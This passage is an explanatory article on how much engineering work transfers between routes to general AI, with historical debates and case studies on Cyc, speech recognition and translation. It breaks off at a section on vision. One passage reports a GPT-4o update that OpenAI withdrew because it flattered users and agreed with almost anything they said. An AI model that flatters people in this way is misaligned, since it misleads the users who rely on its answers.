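# Whether narrow engineering effort transfers across different routes to general AI

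## What could carry over from one route to general AI to another?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people can do. Narrow AI does a single job or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Researchers are pursuing general AI by several routes, or families of methods. Most of the money goes into one route, which is training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with more data and computation. Other routes also have well-known researchers and have recently attracted funding. If one of them overtakes language models, only some of the work on language models will carry over to it.

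### What counts as general

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Without a shared definition, some commentators deny that anyone will ever reach AGI, while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI; *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports both views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that much of the disagreement over when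 AGI will arrive is about what the term means.

A definition of general AI used to compare routes should describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families, based on breadth of tasks, ability to move between tasks, a list of capabilities, or a unifying mechanism. A definition based on mechanism would decide in advance which routes count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by defining general AI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It tests ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then a leading model, scored 57%; both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but their list differs (it omits speed, for example),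 and they propose comparing systems with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a program in which layers of simple connected units pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so the weights come to hold what the network has learned.

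The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. With text, the network learns by guessing a missing word, so nobody has to label the data. Post-training then shapes particular skills and behaviour. Developers may show the model good examples or reward it for answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers instead, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *RLVE* (2025) gives two simple examples, sorting a list and solving a Sudoku. The Sudoku checker only tests whether the grid obeys the rules, so it needs no stored solution.

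To learn many skills, a model needs more than a question and a checker. It needs an RL environment, which is a simulated setting with tools, tasks and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might have to build a pivot table, which the grader compares with a reference. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell these environments, and heard of prices from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. This is a very pure form of narrow engineering, because buyers pay for one simulated program and one grader at a time.

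Around the finished model, developers put a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, its compute multiplier is 3. The multiplier can change with scale. The research group Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's multiplier was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Small experiments understate scale-dependent improvements like this one.

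### The main routes

There is no official list, but six families cover most of what people propose.

In the route just described, developers scale up language models by enlarging the network, the data and the computation, and then add post-training and scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues observe that since early 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

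An agent that learns from experience acts, sees what follows, receives a reward and improves, with little or no human writing to imitate. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect such agents to reach superhuman ability. Both have since started companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Its investor Sequoia Capital describes the goal as a system that discovers knowledge "without relying on human data". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*), which is roughly the power a human brain uses.

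A world model is a learned model of an agent's surroundings in which the agent can try out actions before taking them. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think general AI should be built mainly on such models, learned more from video and other sensory data than from text.

For brain-like learning, researchers would have to work out the human brain's learning algorithms and then write their own version. No such system exists yet. Steven Byrnes, who has written about the idea at length, expects it to draw little on language models.

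Brain emulation would copy a particular brain by scanning its cells and connections in enough detail to simulate them on a computer. This requires a good account of how neurons behave and scanning equipment that no AI lab is building for its own purposes, but not a theory of how brains think.

Hand-coded knowledge is the oldest of the six routes. People write down facts and rules, and a program reasons with them. Few researchers now expect it to reach general AI by itself, though related methods survive. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle-solver that uses a search for short programs and some built-in pattern-matchers, with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Case and Danger don't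 want a return to purely hand-built AI. They also combined their program with a neural one, and the pair scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard.

That last result shows that the routes overlap. RLVR already brings a kind of learning from experience into language models, and agents that learn by reward can use world models to practise in. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists scaling and paradigm changes as two of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. More would probably carry over between closely related routes than between, say, language models and brain emulation.

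### What there is to reuse

The work on any route leaves behind several sorts of thing, and they travel very differently:

- Ideas, including the knowledge of what failed. These cost almost nothing to copy once someone publishes them.
- Data: text, recordings, human ratings, and the records of successful attempts that RL environments produce.
- Trained weights. The numbers make sense only inside a network of the same design. There is a way round this, distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one's outputs.
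- Algorithms and software, from training methods to scaffolds and code that suits one kind of chip.
- Chips, along with the data centres that house them. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that now train language models began, as the name says, as hardware for computer graphics.
- Tests. The faculties in Burnell and colleagues' framework say nothing about mechanism, so the same tests could serve any route. One catch is that they test whole systems, so a score depends partly on the harness.
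- People, who take their skills and habits with them.

One object can fall under several of these categories. Barber and Denain found that labs use the same RL environment for training, testing and generating data.

Ineffable Intelligence is a useful case because it rejects much of the dominant route. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer. Yet it will run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Its methods come from DeepMind's game-playing systems, and it has hired from DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* by Kahn (2026). So the chips, the people and some of the ideas carry over, but the large stock of human text will not if the company does what it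 says.

### Between tasks and between methods

Transfer is the saving that work on one thing brings to another, and the word covers two situations that people often run together.

Within one method, work on one task can help with another. For example, a developer can turn a pretrained network into a radiology model by training it a little more on X-ray images. This costs much less than training a model from scratch because the developer reuses the network's weights.

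A model's weights may be the part least likely to carry over from one method to another. A language model's weights can serve thousands of tasks, but a brain emulation couldn't use them because it has a different structure and takes its settings from a scan. Evidence that language models generalise well from task to task is therefore of very little use in judging what a different method could take from them.

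With AlphaGo, by contrast, the training method carried over but the trained player did not. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, but it could do nothing except play Go. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021) pointed out that the procedure that produced it was general. Later versions needed less and less that was specific to Go. Ten years after that match, the procedure is part of what investors in Ineffable are paying for.

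### A saving ratio

Call the route that came first A and the new one B. A simple measure of transfer is

$$T = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of B given the work on A}}{\text{cost of B from scratch}}$$

T is 0 if the work on A doesn't help with B, and 1 if it leaves no work to do on B. T can also be negative, for instance if A uses chips or people that B needs. The same formula works for two tasks within one method.

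Here is an example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of cost.

| Part of the work | B from scratch | B after the work on A |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 40 | 10 |
| Chips | 30 | 5 |
| Software | 20 | 15 |
| Ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

T is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. It is the average of the savings on each part (75% on data, 83% on chips, 25% on software and nothing on ideas), weighted by the part's cost from scratch. A route that mostly needs new ideas would therefore have a low T even if all the chips and code carried over.

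If B needs no human data, as Ineffable hopes, the data row disappears. B then takes 60 from scratch and 30 after reuse, so T = 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. None of the data work on A helps B, yet T has barely changed, and B takes less to finish than before, 30 instead of 40.

B's savings are therefore a different quantity from the share of A's work that gets reused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A cost 1,000: 500 for data, 400 for chips, 80 for software and 20 for ideas. If a part counts as reused whenever B draws on it at all, B reuses 980 of the 1,000 in the version with data and 480 in the version without. The reused share of A falls from 98% to 48%, while T falls only from 0.6 to 0.5.

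An investor in A who wonders whether the money was wasted should look at the reused share. Someone estimating how soon a rival route could arrive needs the remaining cost, 40 or 30, rather than either ratio.

Nobody can observe what B would have cost without A, so the ratio's denominator is always an estimate. The chip saving in the table assumes that B gets A's hardware cheaply, but a start-up that rents GPUs pays the market price and mainly saves the years it would have taken to design them. A bigger problem is that T differs depending on whether it is measured in money or time. Suppose most of B's budget goes on chips and data, but B also needs an insight that takes ten years to find. If the work on A does nothing to bring that insight closer, T could be 0.6 in money and close to 0 in years.

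## Is general intelligence better reached by stages or by a direct attempt?

Suppose a lab could build general AI directly for 100 units of money, or first spend 30 on a series of limited systems. If those systems reduce the cost of building the general one by a fraction T, the staged approach costs 30 + (1 − T) × 100. With T at 0.6, the total is 70, which is 30 less than the direct attempt. If T is only 0.2, the total rises to 110, and the stages are worthwhile only if the lab can sell the limited systems for more than 10.

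People have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly without numbers. They have used "stage" to mean different things, such as a chess program, an artificial insect, or a learning algorithm that so far solves only easy problems. T could be high for one of these and close to zero for another.

### The first-step fallacy

Early AI researchers worked on one skill at a time and expected each to reveal something about all the others. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the period, which says they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

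In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the field area by area and repeatedly found early success followed by a halt. The chess program that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Machine translation began well, because a mechanical dictionary is easy to build, and then received about $16 million from five government agencies over ten years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on translation, explained that researchers had solved many problems, but these were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

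Dreyfus thought that his opponents misread their early results because they pictured intelligence as a continuum, with their programs at the low end and people further up. He compared them to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to get gold out of lead, and to a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting closer to the moon. He later used Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of it as the belief that AI has been "inching along a continuum" ever since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress.

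Bayes' rule makes the point exact. An early success should raise confidence in a method only if it was more likely on a path that reaches the goal than on one that stops short:

$$\frac{P(\text{reaches}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{stops short}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{reaches})}{P(\text{stops short})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{reaches})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{stops short})}$$

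Suppose someone gives a method a 20% chance of leading to general AI. If a method that does lead there has a 90% chance of producing an impressive demonstration, and a dead end has an 80% chance, then seeing the demonstration raises the estimate only to 22%.

Mitchell gave three examples of systems that people had mistaken for first steps toward general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. GPT-3 now looks different from the other two, because OpenAI built its successors by broadly the same method, with more computation and more post-training, whereas nobody built anything general out of Deep Blue. Dreyfus's warning was sound, but it gives no way of telling in advance which first steps lead toward general AI. Even work on translation, his clearest case of failure, turned out to matter, since Google researchers introduced the transformer in a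 2017 paper on machine translation.

A long run of different successes, such as language models have had, is better evidence than one demonstration, because a dead end would probably have become apparent earlier. But an average score can rise for years while one necessary ability fails to improve, so someone who shares Dreyfus's worry has more reason to look for abilities that are not improving. One example is storing new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 still scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

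*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an irritated reply by Seymour Papert of MIT, has a section on the empirical and the a priori parts of Dreyfus's case. The two are still worth separating. The empirical part, a record of stalled projects, has held up well. The a priori part led Dreyfus to conclude that language and pattern recognition would need machines quite unlike digital computers, but digital computers now do both. In his defence, he was attacking programs made of explicit rules, and researchers got good results with language only after they mostly stopped writing such rules. He had said himself that people eventually got gold from lead, once they had left alchemy for chemistry and nuclear physics.

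### Results that do not add up

Allen Newell, Simon's partner on the losing chess program, worried instead about how psychology was building up its findings. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) comments on the papers at a psychology symposium, which he admired but could not see ever adding up to a theory of the mind. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as nature or nurture and serial or parallel processing. He expected thirty more years of this work to produce only more of the same. One finding, about how people report different sounds played into each ear, had led to hundreds of papers in 18 years. A new explanation had just appeared in *Science*, and Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter either.

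Newell attributed the problem to what programmers call the control structure, which determines which operation runs when. People can do the same task by several methods, so an experimenter who studies one or two mechanisms and leaves out the control structure can always think of another method that would have given the same data. He suggested that psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the whole task, study one complex task such as chess in all its aspects, or write a single program that does many tasks, such as everything in a standard intelligence test. He took the third approach himself. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on a general problem-solving system, Soar, until he died in 1992.

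Newell did not aim this argument at AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation" because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors had done and more. His argument counts against narrow steps in AI only where people build the parts separately and leave coordinating them for later.

Language models carry out his single-program idea to an extent he could hardly have expected, since one model can take almost any written test. But no one had to work out the control structure, because training produced something that serves the same purpose. This is enough for an engineer, but a psychologist who wanted an explanation is not much better off, because the model is a second complicated mind to study through small experiments.

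### Complete creatures first

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought it was a mistake to build human skills one by one, but he still wanted to proceed by stages. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed building whole creatures from the start. Even the simplest would sense and act in the real world, and each later version would add abilities on top of those that already worked. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and less than half a billion to get from insects to people, so Brooks inferred that moving about and reacting were the hard part and that reasoning would come fairly easily afterwards.

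Brooks's robots kept no map and made no plans. The University at Buffalo course page *Brooks* (2003) gives his maxim as "Use the world as its own model". Small circuits ran in parallel, each triggered by a few signals, and a fixed order of priority determined which one took control. In a robot that collects drink cans, the circuit for the hand might take over when the view stops moving and a streak of red appears. This design avoids Newell's gap, because a robot that has to get down a corridor without crashing needs its circuits coordinated from the start.

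The can example comes from David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist who replied to Brooks in the same volume of the journal. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) accepted that much behaviour needs no concepts, but doubted that the method would extend much beyond insects. A circuit tuned to red streaks and shiny circles can help a robot pick up a cola can, but not a coffee cup. To see that the two tasks are alike, the robot needs a more abstract description of both. A household robot making a midnight snack has to weigh taste against diet and comfort, which a fixed ranking of urges can't do. When a radio repairman's usual fixes fail, he works out what might be wrong, while Brooks's robots could only fall back on simpler behaviour. More circuits could patch each of these problems, but the number needed would grow with the number of situations. In terms of the saving ratio, Kirsh expected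 the insect stage to save little on the human one.

Language models went through the stages in the opposite order. They learned to write essays and prove theorems without first learning to move around, so Brooks was wrong if he meant that mobility has to come first. He could fairly reply that the models learned from text written by people, who have bodies and whose ancestors went through the earlier stages, so the models may have inherited the results. That would be a case of very high transfer from the evolutionary route to language models.

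Kirsh fares better in the comparison. He thought human abilities took off because language lets each generation store what it has learned and pass it on. He also argued for symbolic representations, which nobody builds into a language model, but he allowed that some other design might have the abilities of a concept user without manipulating symbols internally.

The insect stage produced something people would pay for. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which sold millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners, though they can't do other household tasks such as making a snack. Another reply to him, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed building a complete agent without a body and running it in an operating system or a database, where experiments are cheap. The RL environments that AI labs now buy are quite similar.

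### Searching for the whole

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual way of working the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover useful building blocks one at a time and leave the work of combining them into a general system for later. Combining the blocks could easily be harder than discovering them. Thirty candidate blocks allow more than a billion different selections (2^30), even before anyone decides how to connect them.

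Jeff Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would itself learn how to produce general AI. It would have to search for three things that people now mostly design by hand:

- the architecture, meaning the layout of the network;
- the learning algorithm, so that the system discovers how to learn;
- the environments in which it learns, which should get harder as it improves.

Clune points to Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. But evolution ran across a whole planet, so the obvious drawback is the amount of computation required. He thinks either approach could reach general intelligence first and that both deserve work.

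For the researcher, this kind of search is a direct attempt, since nobody builds a limited system as a step towards the next. The search would still pass through many limited systems, as evolution did, but it wouldn't rely on anyone's guess about which ones come first. Dreyfus accused the early researchers of guessing this wrongly.

People designed the transformer behind language models by hand, and they still build many of the environments. But the learning algorithm came about in a way closer to Clune's idea, by accident. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and it gained some ability to learn as a result. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

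### Stages of a single learner

The Alberta Plan, published in 2022 by Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski of the University of Alberta, has twelve steps, none of them a skill like chess or translation. In the first, a learner with a fixed set of input features must keep making good predictions as the world changes. In the second, it must find useful features for itself. Later steps add predictions about its own future experience, then control of its actions, then planning with a learned model of the world. The last few steps are prototypes of complete agents, ending with one that extends the abilities of a person or another agent. The agent learns at every moment from ordinary experience, with no separate training period.

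Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski noticed a circular problem in their plan. Researchers need the component algorithms before they can assemble a complete agent, but they need to assemble one to know which components it requires. Sutton and his colleagues propose working on both at once and not treating the order of the steps as strict. In doing so, they admit that some of the stages may turn out to be the wrong ones.

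Still, more carries over between these stages than between separate skills. A chess program is of almost no help to someone writing a translator, but a better way of finding features would go into every later agent on the list. The *General AI Challenge* (2017) instead made its stages lessons in a curriculum. Entrants had to build a single learner that could work through a series of tasks, gaining skills as it went.

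Dreyfus's objection still applies, because a learner that does well on small problems may fail on big ones. Mitchell recalls that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but failed on complex ones. The approach looked like a dead end until about 2010, when large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training techniques made the same family of methods work. Small-scale results had led people first to overestimate neural networks and then to underestimate them.

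Language models learn in large training runs, and their weights then stay mostly fixed while people use them. They have gained a very wide range of abilities this way without completing the Alberta Plan's first step, so those abilities evidently do not require uninterrupted learning. But the score of zero for long-term memory is in the area the Alberta Plan addresses first. It is an open question whether developers can make up for this weakness with larger prompts and outside notes or will have to go back and solve the problem Sutton started with.

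### Learning speed in place of generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, would replace general AI as the goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They think the goal is confused because people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, and ordinary computers beat him easily. Evolution equipped people for a narrow range of tasks, and they don't notice the tasks outside that range because they can't do them.

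Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns a new task, so researchers don't have to test every skill separately. The result still depends on which new tasks somebody picks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide what counts as useful.

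Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to an earlier version of the argument. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough, so people reach only a tiny part of what is computable. This is true, but it doesn't help a developer much in choosing what to build, because the developer needs to know how much one learner can cover on a realistic budget.

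Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a fixed budget spread over more tasks leaves less for each. This assumes that learning one task saves nothing on the next. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 1 unit of the budget when learned separately, but transfer saves a fraction T on every task after the first. The total is then 1 + 99 × (1 − T), which is 100 units when T is 0 and 10.9 when T is 0.9. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but they also warn of negative transfer, where tasks compete for capacity in the network and performance on them gets worse. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, which succeeded because it was trained and designed for that one job.

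They also concede that a broad system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts, as models that send each query to a subset of their weights already do. This weakens their slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a single system might do both with a separate part for each. Their view is at least compatible with the Bitter Lesson, Sutton's observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat those built on human knowledge, because a designer may need to know less and less about proteins and still gain by working only on them.

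This reverses the usual order of stages, since the fast learner comes first and the narrow systems are built from it. Pretraining followed by post-training already looks rather like this, though Goldfeder and colleagues distrust language models and would prefer a system with a world model, partly because errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability e, then n steps all go right with probability (1 − e)^n, so with e at 1% the chance is 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500. But this assumes that the model never notices a mistake. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so its chances don't shrink in the same way.

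### The straight shot and gradual release

The commercial version of the dispute began in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They described it as the first "straight-shot" lab, with safe superintelligence as its one goal and only product. They reasoned partly that this would free the company from the distractions of selling chatbots, such as keeping customers happy and responding to rivals' releases. They were betting that intermediate products would take more effort than they saved.

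OpenAI has argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing steadily more capable systems over time. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that weaker versions should come out first to give governments and the public time to adjust and to avoid having only one chance to get things right. In March 2025 the company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, and that its caution over releasing GPT-2 in 2019 reflected that view. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

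Sutskever's original plan was mainly about how to build general AI, while OpenAI's case is mainly about how to release it. A lab can take a direct approach to one and a staged approach to the other. It might build a general learner directly and release it in small steps, or work through twelve stages in private and publish only the last. OpenAI built its systems fairly directly, by scaling up one general method, and released them gradually, so its success is poor evidence that narrow systems are good steps towards general ones.

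There is better evidence that gradual release teaches developers things they would otherwise miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days had to withdraw the update because it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked fine. Users found the fault very quickly once the update reached millions of people, and OpenAI could restore the old version.

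Releasing a system, watching it and repairing it works only while its failures are small enough to reverse. The first-step fallacy also applies to safety. If a weak model would behave well whether or not the method is safe at higher levels of ability, its good behaviour is little evidence that a much stronger successor will be safe. A schedule of public releases also doesn't limit what a lab builds and uses internally.

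Sutskever has moved towards gradual release. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the straight-shot plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because there is a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. He said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. He compared the system he had in mind to a very able fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. Releasing such a system would be part of building it, because it would gain many of its abilities only after people had put it to work.

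## When AI changed methods before, what was kept and what was discarded?

Whether early stages prove useful depends on how much of the work survives a change of method, and AI has been through several such changes. In the best-known account of them, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that they follow a pattern. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their programs, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and somebody overtakes them with a more general method that uses far more computation for search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if its price were fixed. He concludes that people should build in methods for making discoveries rather than what they have already discovered.

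Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who wanted to build complete creatures first, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the human work had only moved, because people still have to design the network, choose how to train it and label the images. He thought labelling images built in knowledge just as much as writing rules did. He wanted researchers to compare the total resources each approach uses, including electricity and human ingenuity.

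Both posts are about which kind of method wins. Six cases have good enough records to show what happens to the losing method's data, code and chips, which is a slightly different question.

### Cyc: knowledge that nobody imported

The largest attempt at the hand-coded route was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stopped making new ones, and he concluded that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He thought people would have to type in common sense until a program had enough knowledge to read and learn by itself. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that roughly a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. Examples are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.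 An inference engine, a program that applies rules of logic, combined these axioms to answer questions. Lenat had planned for Cyc to begin learning from ordinary language in the mid-1990s.

During a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI might improve, the economist Robin Hanson in effect made a prediction about transfer between routes. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) wrote that if knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should import the knowledge in Lenat's knowledge base, Cyc, and translate it into their own formats, since no other collection was close to its size. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of it was fake knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random string and see what the program could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc could do little beyond counting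 and some simple logic. Hanson pointed out that the same swap would ruin a person's conversation too.

By 2011, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the debate's predictions and sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because the most advanced AI systems don't need to import anything from Cyc. Cyc has grown to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to a history by Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. As far as anyone can tell, those assertions didn't save the builders of language models any work or money.

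*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's philosophy may have failed to spread because the system was closed, but the format of its knowledge probably mattered more. A public subset, OpenCyc, was free to download for about fifteen years, and hardly anyone built on it. Cyc stored knowledge as axioms, which are useful only to a program that can reason with them. Language models learn from sentences, which the web supplied in enormous numbers. Lenat had argued, correctly, that text leaves out common sense, because nobody bothers to write that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet. But people write billions of sentences consistent with that fact and very few that contradict it, which was enough for a network that learns by predicting text.

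One of Lenat's examples stayed useful longer than his axioms. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Terry Winograd had published a very similar pair in 1972, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Random guessing scores 50%. OpenAI reported 70.7% for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 88% for GPT-3 a year later, and neither model used hand-entered facts.

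Some techniques and people also carried over. Ramanathan Guha, an early Cyc engineer who went to Google, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that methods rooted in Cyc, such as ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have touched most people's lives. His work on Cyc means he isn't neutral, and it is hard to know whether others would have invented these methods anyway. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, still hoped to combine language models with reasoning like Cyc's, so that a person could check every step of an argument. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, have used a language model to propose new entries for a hand-built knowledge base. If that works at scale, the newer route will have helped the older one by greatly reducing manual data entry, the reverse of what Hanson expected.

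### Speech recognition: one part at a time

From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a series of states, each a fragment of a speech sound, which the program cannot observe directly. It has only acoustic measurements, X, usually a hundred sets of them per second. To transcribe a recording, the program looks for the words W that maximise

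$$P(W)\times P(X\mid W)$$

A language model gives the first term, the probability that someone would say those words. For the second term, a pronouncing dictionary turns the words into sounds, the Markov model turns the sounds into states, and an acoustic model gives the probability of the measurements in each state. Engineers built the acoustic model from mixtures of bell curves.

Around 1990 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan worked out how to replace only the bell curves. A neural network naturally gives the probability of a state s given a measurement x, which is the wrong way round for the formula, but Bayes' rule turns it over:

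$$P(x\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(s)}$$

P(x) is the same for every candidate transcription, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. The rest of the recogniser is unchanged.

This hybrid brought modest gains on the computers of the time. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft tried it with a much deeper network, trained on about 300 hours of telephone calls, and the share of words it got wrong on a standard test fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. Training needed a state label for every hundredth of a second of speech. No human could have supplied these, so the old recogniser did, by matching each recording to its transcript. The older system thus helped train its replacement before engineers discarded it.

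End-to-end networks, which convert sound to letters or pieces of words without a pronouncing dictionary, took longer to catch up. In 2015, one from Google got 14.1% of words wrong in voice searches, or 10.3% with a separate language model, while the company's best hybrid got 8.0% wrong. By the end of 2017, an improved version had reached 5.6%, against 6.7% for the conventional system. Engineers could then discard the dictionary, the states and the alignments.

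Speech researchers kept the recordings, transcripts and tests. Seide's experiment used telephone calls from Switchboard, a collection that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991, when nobody was planning for deep learning. Researchers also kept one piece of hand-encoded knowledge, the mel scale, which psychologists devised in the 1930s to match how people hear pitch. Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio, still receives sound divided into bands on this scale.

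### Translation: the same texts, a different learner

Statistical translation systems of the 2000s used a phrase table, a huge list of phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. Programs extracted the table from texts available in two languages, such as parliamentary debates. To translate a sentence, the system cut it into phrases, looked each one up, tried different orders and used a language model to choose the most fluent result.

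In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained a neural network on 12 million English–French sentence pairs from a public translation contest. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, while a phrase-based system scored 33.3 on the same test. Using the network to re-rank the phrase-based system's thousand best candidates for each sentence raised the score to 36.5. Two years later Google began moving its public service to neural networks, after human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in neural translations than in phrase-based ones. The 2017 transformer paper used parallel texts from the same 2014 contest and reached 41.8.

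Neural translation kept the data and the evaluation score almost unchanged but discarded the phrase tables. However, neural systems needed more text to perform well. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a phrase-based system and a neural system on increasing amounts of English–Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural system scored 1.6, too low to be useful. The neural system was slightly ahead by 24 million words, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Changing methods at that stage would not have improved translation for a language with few parallel texts.

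Sutton's account of hand-built knowledge losing to computation only partly fits translation. The phrase tables were learned from data, and so were the bell curves in speech recognition. Engineers discarded both anyway, because the learned numbers had meaning only inside the method that produced them.

### Vision: ImageNet and a pair of gaming cards

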